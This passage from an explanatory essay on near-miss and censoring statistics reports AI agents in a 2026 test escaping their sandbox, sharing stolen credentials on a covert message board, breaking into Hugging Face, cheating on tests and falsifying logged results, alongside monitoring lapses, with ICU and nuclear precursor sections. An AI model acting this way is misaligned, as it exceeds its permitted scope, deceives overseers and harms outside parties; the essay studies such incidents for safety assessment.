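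Fatemi and colleagues count a case as a death even when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. A program trained on these records learns that the patient's state led to death, even if continued treatment might have worked.

The researchers also cite doctors' and nurses' notes as confirming that dead-ends exist. All three patients whose notes they publish had orders not to attempt resuscitation, and each patient's notes mention a move to comfort care alone. These notes are evidence of what staff and families believed, but they don't prove those beliefs were right. In one case, however, the values dropped about 36 hours before the order, while the patient was still receiving full treatment, so the decline was real, although a nurse had already mentioned comfort care in a note from around the time of the drop.

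In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often doctors might give up on patients who could recover. They studied 2,391 people who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died without anyone knowing whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but the researchers included them because doctors may have limited their treatment too.

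Thirty-eight specialists, in groups of three or four, reviewed the 1,431 cases. Each estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, and in 227 (16%) everyone in the group did. At least one put it at 10% or more in 203 cases, and everyone in the group did in 18. Most of these patients probably had a slim chance at best, but the specialists often could not rule out recovery.

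Nobody can check these estimates. The specialists may have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had worked in a field where doctors cannot learn whether a prognosis was right after withdrawing life support. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered woke up after more than 91 hours. Those who recovered were less severely ill on average, but some late awakenings could still be missing from the data because life support was withdrawn first.

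The recovery rate would be 26% if none of the 1,431 patients could have recovered, and 86% if all of them could have. Counting the 564 deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest as unavoidable lowers the upper figure to 62%, which still leaves a very wide range. An analyst could treat withdrawals as censored instead of as deaths, but the censoring is informative because doctors withdraw treatment from the patients they think are worst off. As Tsiatis proved, an analyst cannot determine from the records alone what would have happened to these patients if treatment had continued.

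Some evidence suggests that careful doctors make few such mistakes. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a protocol that usually requires at least seven days of observation. Some patients continued to receive life support despite poor test results, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery. Other hospitals may act sooner. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was unclear.

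These studies concern coma and brain injury, so they cannot show how many of the sepsis patients died because doctors gave up too early. If hospitals used the flags to decide when to stop treatment, the problem would grow, because each resulting death would enter later training data as proof that the flag was right. Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use their method on its own to exclude patients from treatment.

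### Deaths after the record ends

In the sepsis study, a patient counts as having died only if death came within 48 hours of the last observation. A patient who was still in intensive care when the 72-hour record ended and died five days later counts as a survivor. This treats a right-censored case as a recovery, so some of the survivors with red flags may have been dying.

This error makes doomed patients look recoverable, so the point of no return appears later than it was. Withdrawing care prematurely makes it appear earlier than it was, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

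Later studies still differ on which deaths to count. *Clin-JEPA* (2026) includes only deaths in intensive care. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses 47,144 stays and counts deaths up to 30 days after discharge. It found that a program trained only to reduce pain favoured doses associated with higher mortality, while one trained to reduce both pain and deaths favoured doses associated with lower mortality. A longer follow-up includes deaths that an early cut-off would miss, but also more deaths that no decision in intensive care could have prevented.

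## AI agents that went beyond their limits in 2025 and 2026

Shen and colleagues could restart their coding agents hundreds of times because the agents worked in sealed containers. In 2025 and 2026, other agents escaped their test environments and reached the systems of real companies, where nobody can rerun what happened. Mohamed Aly Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* collects published accounts of 22 incidents in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside the limits its operator had approved. It also covers 102 evaluations, which test how agents behave over several steps. All the incidents and evaluations date from January 2025 to September 2026.

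### How an attempt can end

Bouke treats a run as a series of attempts, up to a fixed budget of K. At each attempt, the run can end in one of four ways:

| Ending | Hazard | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | s | The agent finishes the task within its permitted scope |
| Safe stopping | g | The agent declares the task impossible or hands it to a person, and does nothing more |
| Escape | e | An action takes effect outside the permitted scope |
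| Outside termination | d | A monitor stops the run |

Otherwise the run continues. A run that uses up its budget is right-censored. If h is the sum of the four hazards, the chance of an escape within K attempts is the cumulative incidence:

F(K) = e(1) + [1 − h(1)] × e(2) + [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × e(3) + … (K terms)

If the hazards stay the same from one attempt to the next, this simplifies to:

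F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With unlimited attempts, the chance of escape approaches e/h, the escape hazard's share of the total.

Suppose an agent is as likely to escape as to finish at each attempt, and nothing else can end the run. If every run continues until the agent escapes or finishes, half will end in escape. Over 10 attempts, the chance of escape is ½ × (1 − 0.98^10), or 9%, if each outcome has a 0.01 chance per attempt, and ½ × (1 − 0.80^10), or 45%, if each has a 0.10 chance. The first figure is lower because 82% of those runs are still going after 10 attempts, so it doesn't show that the agent is safer. An operator willing to accept a 5% chance of escape could allow five attempts at the lower rate and none at the higher one.

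If a task is impossible, s is zero and the long-run chance of escape is e/(e + g + d). An agent that never gives up and has no monitor will eventually escape, however small e is. An agent that has a 1% chance of escaping and a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt has a 10% long-run chance of escape.

In an experiment that Bouke cites, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave OpenAI's GPT-5 coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Letting it flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. It is unclear from these rates whether the model stopped more often or tried to cheat less.

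The model describes when an agent escapes, which may be long after the escape became unavoidable. For example, two agents might both escape at their tenth attempt. An engineer could have stopped one at any time up to the ninth, but the other had scheduled its escape at its third attempt, on a server the engineer could not reach. Each counts as one escape at attempt 10, so both affect the estimated hazard equally. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know whether stopping the agent at each earlier attempt would have worked.

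### Blocked attempts as near misses

Bouke splits the escape hazard into two parts:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. If a barrier blocks the attempt, the run continues. A blocked attempt at something harmful is a near miss, and counting only escapes leaves out this evidence about the agent's behaviour.

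In an invented example, two agents each take 1,000 steps and escape twice, so both have an escape hazard of 0.2% per step. The first made 40 attempts, and the barrier blocked 38. The second made four, and the barrier blocked two. If a company then runs both behind a barrier that blocks half of all attempts, the first agent's hazard rises to 2% per step, while the second's stays at 0.2%. Over 50 steps, if nothing else ends the run, the first has a 64% chance of escaping and the second about 10%.

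Real agents also differ in how often their attempts at prohibited actions succeed. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another experiment that Bouke cites, agents made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only three (12%). Counting only successes makes the agents in the second experiment look much safer, although they tried more often.

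The agent's tendency is hard to separate completely from the barrier's effect. An agent may give up after a block or look for another way round, so a depends partly on what the barrier has already done. Tests behind a strong barrier may therefore mislead a company that plans to use a weaker one. Few evaluations provide even this much information. Only 11 of the 102 score blocked attempts separately from successful ones, and another 12 do so in part.

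### What the incident reports contain

Of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, 12 came from evaluations, six from internal tests, and only one from ordinary use. In the other three, agents reached public services from a training or evaluation environment. In 20 of the 22, the agent's action took effect outside its permitted scope. The remaining two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test environment.

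Companies mostly write incident reports after something has got out, so the collection leaves out most attempts that a barrier stopped. These figures therefore do not show that barriers usually fail. Bouke notes that the reports omit the number of blocked attempts before the successful one, so neither a nor b can be estimated from them.

The reports also leave out much of what happened before the escape. Six describe tasks that the agent could not have completed within its limits, while nine do not make clear whether it could have. Thirteen state that the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five do not mention stopping. A second coder, who had not seen the original answers, agreed with them in 86% of incidents on whether several agents worked together, 77% on safe stopping and 55% on whether the task was possible. In most disagreements about whether the task was possible, one coder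 inferred an answer and the other recorded "unknown", so the count of six impossible tasks is uncertain.

In the remaining four incidents, the agent stopped, tried to stop or appealed to someone else:

- Google's Gemini broke into three real targets during a test, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.
- A research model from the AI company Anthropic stopped its attack after realising that the computer it had broken into had nothing to do with its task.
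- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times.
- A Claude 4 model, in a designed experiment, reported its concerns to regulators and the media without permission, which Bouke counts as an escape.

A safe-stopping hazard of zero can mislead, as in the Opus case, where the agent was inclined to stop but the test environment gave it no working way to do so. The Gemini case fits the model less well. Bouke treats it as safe stopping but also records an effect outside the permitted scope, so if only the first ending counts, the runs had already ended in escape. A model that stops at the first escape omits what the agent did next, which may determine how much harm follows.

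Recent incidents may also be missing because discovery and disclosure take time. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later and disclosed it 44 days after that.

The evaluations should be better suited to estimating hazards, since researchers control them and can record every step. But only 26 of the 102 treat safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 79 do not distinguish runs that used up their budget from runs that failed, so an analyst cannot tell which runs were censored. Twenty-six evaluations released full or partial step-by-step records, but none contained everything the estimate needs. The closest has 840 runs and records both blocked and successful attempts, but not whether agents stopped safely.

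### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest and best documented incident in the audit happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

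Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agents' transcripts. Together they give this sequence, with times in UTC:

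| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to OpenAI's internal software-download service, the first known case |
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the service and fails |
| 12 May | An agent uses the service to leave a message asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and write to Hugging Face using other people's leaked credentials |
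| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity crashes the service; staff find the intrusion and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
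| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
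| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The table includes near misses as well as escapes. Other agents found a way onto the internet 18 days after the agent's failure on 8 May. On 6 July, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents got through about 35 hours later. On 9 July, network controls stopped an agent, which then found a way round them. OpenAI says agents made other unsuccessful attempts but gives no total, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the barriers held.

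### Why the dates differ

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says that agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, two days before the date OpenAI gives. Hugging Face's technical timeline probably explains the difference. The company recovered attacker actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but says the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure. Counting back that long from the last action gives the early hours of 11 July, which matches OpenAI's date. According to OpenAI, on 9 July the agents were breaking into another organisation's test environment, which they later used to attack Hugging Face.

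Bouke dates the same incident to May, which is reasonable if the event is the first action outside the permitted scope, since agents were already using other people's Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. But measuring only the time to the first escape would put the endpoint more than six weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about when the new message board started on 8 July, with OpenAI giving 16:01 and METR about 23:00. METR says the agent behind the board had discovered how to create entries seven hours before it sent its first message, so OpenAI seems to have dated the first entry, and METR the first message meant for other agents.

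A smaller disagreement is about when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, which it did as a customer worried about its own data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the date as 16 July, while OpenAI's more detailed report gives 17 July.

The date of detection depends on what counts as detection. OpenAI gives 19 July, just over eight days after the first secrets left Hugging Face. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its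 significance.

Hugging Face found the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with the detection. The company cut off access on 13 July, so it probably detected the intrusion between the first theft on 11 July and that date. From these dates alone, the detection time is interval-censored.

### When OpenAI could last have prevented it

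The harm considered here is the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face, at 04:38 on 11 July. If OpenAI could have stopped every agent instantly, it could have prevented the theft until minutes beforehand. On 19 July, however, staff needed 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to begin stopping the runs. At that speed, they would have needed an alert by about 23:00 on 10 July to prevent the theft. This deadline is an original estimate and may be slightly too late, because OpenAI did not finish blocking new runs until 20 July.

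No such alert came. The last known opportunity was the decision to resume testing on 7 July, if we count only responses that staff had a reason to consider. Staff had rebuilt the service and closed the weakness they knew about, so resuming may have looked safe to them. But other people in the company had seen the message board, so whether 7 July was a point of no return depends on whether we judge the decision by what the leaders who made it knew or by what the whole company knew.

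OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. At the pace of 19 July, that would have left at least 18 hours to spare. But OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident, much as Uber reran the Tempe crash with software it revised afterwards. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

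The same rule might also have reduced the harm to OpenAI itself. At 14:43 on 19 July, over two and a half hours after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets stored by the company. At 15:59, they took full control of one of its servers. A pause by 12:35 would have prevented both, but OpenAI did not link the alert to ExploitGym until later, so staff may not have known which runs to pause.

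Each further harm became unavoidable at a different time. Stopping the agents at noon on 11 July would have been too late to protect the first secrets, but early enough to keep the agents from running commands on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon or downloading its private code on 13 July.

The accounts do not show when the agents themselves became unlikely to turn back. Estimating this with Shen and colleagues' method would require restarting the agents from many earlier moments, with copies of the message board, the other agents and the outside companies' systems. METR could not even query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

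No one can tell how far the intrusion would have gone without the mass stoppage on 12 July, which removed all 11 of the agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed the runs but does not know why. The censoring was unrelated to the danger if the cause was routine maintenance, but informative if the agents had overloaded the system, as they did on 4 July. The censoring on 13 July was certainly informative, because Hugging Face cut off access in response to the attack.

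The order of events within a few minutes is also uncertain. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked its method against 20 exact times. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them the agent had falsified some of the recorded results. METR had AI agents read most of the material using GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack.

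### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke uses these figures to compare the two groups. If agents discussed D tasks in all, the share of never-solved tasks that came up was 0.93D/198, and the share of the other 700 was 0.07D/700. The unknown D cancels out:

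(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51.

Agents with unsolved tasks also had more attempts, because solving a task ends the run, so the ratio of 47 does not mean that they were 47 times as likely to break the rules at each attempt. Suppose that every agent has a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt. If it also has a 20% chance of finishing at each attempt, about 5% of runs end in escape. If it can never finish or stop, 63% of runs end in escape within 100 attempts. The ratio is then about 13, even though the chance of escaping at each attempt is the same. OpenAI's data partly fit this explanation, since almost no agents used the board at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort, compared with about 7% at the highest.

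Whether a task has ever been solved is also an imperfect proxy for whether it is possible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, but only 22% had never been solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had found some correct answers by other routes.

Many agents with impossible tasks had worked out the expected answer by cheating and could have ended their runs early, since OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it. They did not submit it because they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had found it. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

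### Why 1,200 agents are not 1,200 observations

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents shared discoveries, credentials and instructions, so these numbers support less precise statistics than their size suggests. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server.

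If the 533 agents had decided independently, the margin of error on a 90% participation rate would be about 2.5 percentage points. By a standard formula for clustered data, a correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents' decisions would make them worth about 10 independent observations:

533 ÷ (1 + 532 × 0.1) = 9.8

The margin of error would then be about 19 points. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value may well have been higher.

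Dependence also makes it hard to predict a group's behavior from tests of single agents. If each of N agents has a chance F of escaping and they act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. For 1,000 agents with a 0.1% chance each, that is 63%. The chance falls to 0.1% if the agents all succeed or fail together, and rises to 100% if no two ever escape together. Bouke points out that keeping agents apart does not guarantee independence, since they may share a model, a task or a weakness in their environment.

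Communication can also change each agent's own chance of escaping. Bouke proposes comparing agents that share findings with agents that do not, giving both groups the same total number of attempts. If sharing only pools their effort, 100 agents with 10 attempts each should escape about as often as one agent with 1,000. METR found signs of a stronger effect. Some agents risked their own runs on experiments that could help only the others, and several crashed as a result. An analyst therefore cannot treat those runs as independent or assume that their endings were unrelated to the danger.

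A few agents refused to join the attack. One concluded that it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. These refusals could have spread through the board the way the attack did, so they are not independent evidence of how often such a model would decline.

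The group of agents is a better unit of observation, but using it leaves very few cases. OpenAI erased the old message board when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, and agents had started a new one by the end of 8 July. This was not an independent second trial, because the research model had been in training while earlier agents were using the old board.

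## Nuclear near misses scored by how close they came

Counting disasters is a poor way to judge how dangerous AI agents are, because there are so few independent cases. The US nuclear industry has had the same problem for decades. Since 1969, only one accident at a US commercial nuclear plant has damaged a reactor's core, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. So the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, also studies events that could have damaged a core but did not. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each one came.

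The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a 1978 review committee, which urged regulators to analyse such precursors as they occurred. One had occurred the year before, when a pressure-relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and that time much of the core melted. The NRC set up the programme after the accident. The programme's list puts the chance of core damage in the 1977 event at one in 1,000.

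### How an event tree produces a score

An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and splits at each safety system according to whether that system works. This is the tree for a large break in the cooling circuit at Davis-Besse:

| Path | Tanks flood the core | Pumps inject stored water | Pumps recirculate water from the sump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
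| 1 | Works | Works | Works | Core safe |
| 2 | Works | Works | Fails | Core damage |
| 3 | Works | Fails | – | Core damage |
| 4 | Fails | – | – | Core damage |

The sump is a pit at the bottom of the reactor building where the escaped water collects. Once the stored water runs low, the pumps have to draw from the sump. The probability of a path is the probability of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

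To score a near miss, analysts treat whatever had really failed as certain to fail and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. If an initiating event took place, the score is the conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance of core damage given what had already happened. If equipment was only out of order for a time, the score is the increase in risk over that period:

score = P(core damage with the faults) − P(core damage without them)

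An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers inspecting Davis-Besse found cracks in three of the nozzles that carry control rods through the top of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), coolant leaking from one nozzle had corroded the steel around it, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant over about 16.5 square inches. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

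The plant's owner found two more faults that autumn. In an accident, debris and peeling paint could have clogged the screen over the emergency sump, and debris in the sump water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed together for at least a year, so the NRC scored the year before the discovery.

The first step was to estimate how likely the vessel was to burst. Experts estimated how large the cavity had been a year earlier. A simulation then modeled its growth at a range of plausible rates and compared each result with the strength of the metal. The lining failed in some of the simulations. The estimated chance of a large break was 3 in a million per hour, or 2.6% over the year, compared with a normal 0.0005%. Including medium and small breaks, the total was about 21%.

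The analysts then put the chance of a clogged sump at 20% after a large break, 3% after a medium one and 0.3% after a small one. Pumps can sometimes run on a partly clogged sump, so the analysis also includes the chance that they could not. These paths contributed most of the risk:

| Break | Chance in the year | What else goes wrong | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.6% | Sump clogs (20%) and the pumps cannot cope (80%) | 0.42% |
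| Medium | 1.5% | Operators fail to cool the reactor quickly (6%) and the high-pressure pumps fail (certain) | 0.09% |
| Medium | 1.5% | Sump clogs (3%) and the pumps cannot cope (50%) | 0.02% |
| Small | 17% | Operators fail to start cooling the reactor (0.1%) and the high-pressure pumps fail (certain) | 0.02% |
| All other paths | | | 0.07% |
| Total | | | 0.62% |

Subtracting the plant's normal risk of about 0.006% gives the official score of 0.6%. No event since then has reached the threshold for a significant precursor.

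### What the score measures

Each score is one minus the probability of recovery. At the start of that year, Davis-Besse had about a 99.4% chance of getting through it without core damage, counting only the responses that its equipment and trained staff could provide. In the same model, the worst path would have lowered that chance to about 83% after a large break and about 20% after the sump clogged. If the point of no return is where recovery stops being more likely than not, this path reaches it when the sump clogs.

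That date depends on which responses are counted, as it did for the deleted database. With the sump clogged, operators might have refilled the storage tank from other tanks on the site. The NRC did not count this option because the staff had no training in it and no analysis showed that it would work.

All these figures come from a model of the plant, not from counts of real accidents. The NRC published no margin of error for the score, but it reran the model with other assumptions. Changing the chance of a break gave results from 0.3% to 3%, and changing the sump's reliability gave results from 0.2% to 4%, although the NRC considered the highest of these unrealistic. Davis-Besse was therefore a significant precursor under every assumption tested for the combined faults, but the score of 6 in 1,000 (0.6%) is only approximate.

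The accident record allows a weak check on the scores as a group. The NRC lists 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2002, and their scores add up to 1.06. If the scores were right on average, about one such event should have ended in core damage. One did, at Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out because it ended that way. But a single accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Two events also account for two-thirds of the total: a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, with a score of 40%, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, with 30%.

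### Three weaknesses in the scores

Adding up scores can count the same risk twice. In an invented example, a group of reactors runs for a total of 1,000 years. Each loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average, its backup generators are out of order 1% of the time, and losing both means core damage. The expected number of accidents is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.3. The 30 power losses each score 1%, which adds up to 0.3. The generators are out of order for ten years in total, and each of those years scores about 3%, which adds another 0.3. The sum is 0.6, twice the expected number, because the analyst has counted the same accidents under both power losses and generator outages.

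The NRC guards against a related error. Its models already assume that equipment is sometimes out for maintenance, so analysts who know the real dates split the period in two. They treat the equipment as certainly unavailable in one part and certainly not under maintenance in the other. This does not remove the overlap in the example, but the overlap matters less for following a trend if it inflates every year's total by a similar amount. The NRC also says precursor data should be only one input to conclusions about safety.

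A model also misses any route to disaster that its builders left out. Most of the NRC's plant models still omit fires and floods inside the plant, although the highest-scoring event on its list is a fire that an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The NRC does score actual fires. When they score broken equipment, its analysts consult the plant owners' fire studies and judge whether the missing risk would lift the event over the threshold, but this helps only with dangers that somebody has already thought of.

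A model can be very wrong even about a part that it includes, such as the sump. A 1975 safety study put the chance of a clogged sump at one in a million, and later models used one in 20,000. By 2005, the NRC's baseline estimate for Davis-Besse was 60% after a typical large break, even before accounting for the extra debris. Almost no accidents had occurred that could have exposed the error.

Barriers can also fail together. The NRC calculated what each of the Davis-Besse faults would have scored alone: about 6 in 10,000 for the damaged vessel, 1 in a million for the sump and 3 in a million for the pumps. These add up to a tenth of the official score. A clogged sump matters little while the vessel is sound, but the damage made a break far more likely. Scoring faults in combination is one of the programme's main advantages over ordinary inspections, which usually score each failing separately.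 But analysts can do this only if they know about all the faults. They search at most the past year of a plant's other reports, and plants do not usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has a spare.

Sometimes a single cause disables both the main system and its spare. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps. Models account for this by estimating shared failures separately. At Davis-Besse, two cooling fans each had a 0.2% chance of being unavailable. If those chances were independent, both fans would be out 4 times in a million, but the model used 160 in a million for a shared failure while running. These estimates are hard to check because shared failures are rare.

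### Why a fixed ratio does not work

An older approach uses a fixed ratio instead of a model. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, an employee of an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing small incidents would reduce deaths in proportion, and that a count of near misses could predict disasters.

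The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports. Analysts examined 24 of them in detail and classed nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Over the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the decade's total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to the total.

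The count also depends on the threshold. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut grid power to half of its safety equipment. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for shutdowns, so it does not count as a precursor. The NRC uses a higher threshold for shutdowns at plants like Waterford, where even a standard loss of cooling would score above the usual one.

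Small incidents may also have different causes from large ones, much as the contacts in Waymo's tests were mostly of different types from those its safety drivers prevented. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge the safety of its refining processes. Those rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with explosions. Heinrich's ratio referred to accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. It may be a fair guide to falls on one staircase, but that is no reason to expect it to hold for reactors or AI agents.

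### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The NRC could study Three Mile Island because its staff survived it. A disaster that kills everyone leaves no one to study it, so it will be missing from every record that people can read. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that such records make the risk look too low. They apply this argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth.

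Their simplest model has a catastrophe with probability P, which humanity survives with probability Q. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 50% and the probability of surviving one, Q, is 10%. Of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no catastrophe and 50 survive one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited worlds, or 9%, therefore have a catastrophe on record, and the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past cannot be used to estimate the probability of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

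Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors should expect their past to contain unusually few eruptions, but the fact that they survived is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. An invented case makes this concrete. People look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, and they know that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. They compare two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period:

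| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for 1 in 11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for 1 in 2 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for 1 in 11 |

The second row contains the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. On its own, this row favours the higher risk, but the first row outweighs it. For k eruptions in n periods, the probability of the whole record is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏQᵏ. Qᵏ does not depend on P, so the best-fitting P is k/n, the observed frequency. Ćirković and colleagues give a formula of the same form for a series of disasters.

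Thomas tests the conclusion by imagining an observer on Mars who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She can treat Earth's history like a series of coin flips. Someone on Earth with the same records has the same evidence, plus the knowledge "I am on Earth", which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. Survivorship bias is a real problem when researchers choose their sample by its outcome. Ten healthy 100-year-olds are weak evidence about their diet if a researcher sought them out for their age, but strong evidence if the researcher picked them at random in their youth and all ten reached 100.

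The step about the observer on Mars is the least secure. Fatal eruptions affect how many people ever live, and on some views, learning which person you are is evidence about how many people there are, so the Martian might have to adjust her estimate too. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such effects, since even a coin flip may change the size of the population, but expects this answer to remain controversial.

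The same reply applies to estimates of natural extinction risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which favours an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. An earlier analysis raised the concern that any species able to study its past must have survived for a long time. Thomas points out that the time needed to develop that ability doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so the correction cancels out.

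Thomas's argument is convincing when the risk is steady and the record is long, but it gives little reassurance about new technology. By the formula for failed restarts, three years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 63%, at 95% confidence. Even that assumes the risk stayed the same as the technology changed.

### What scoring AI near misses would take

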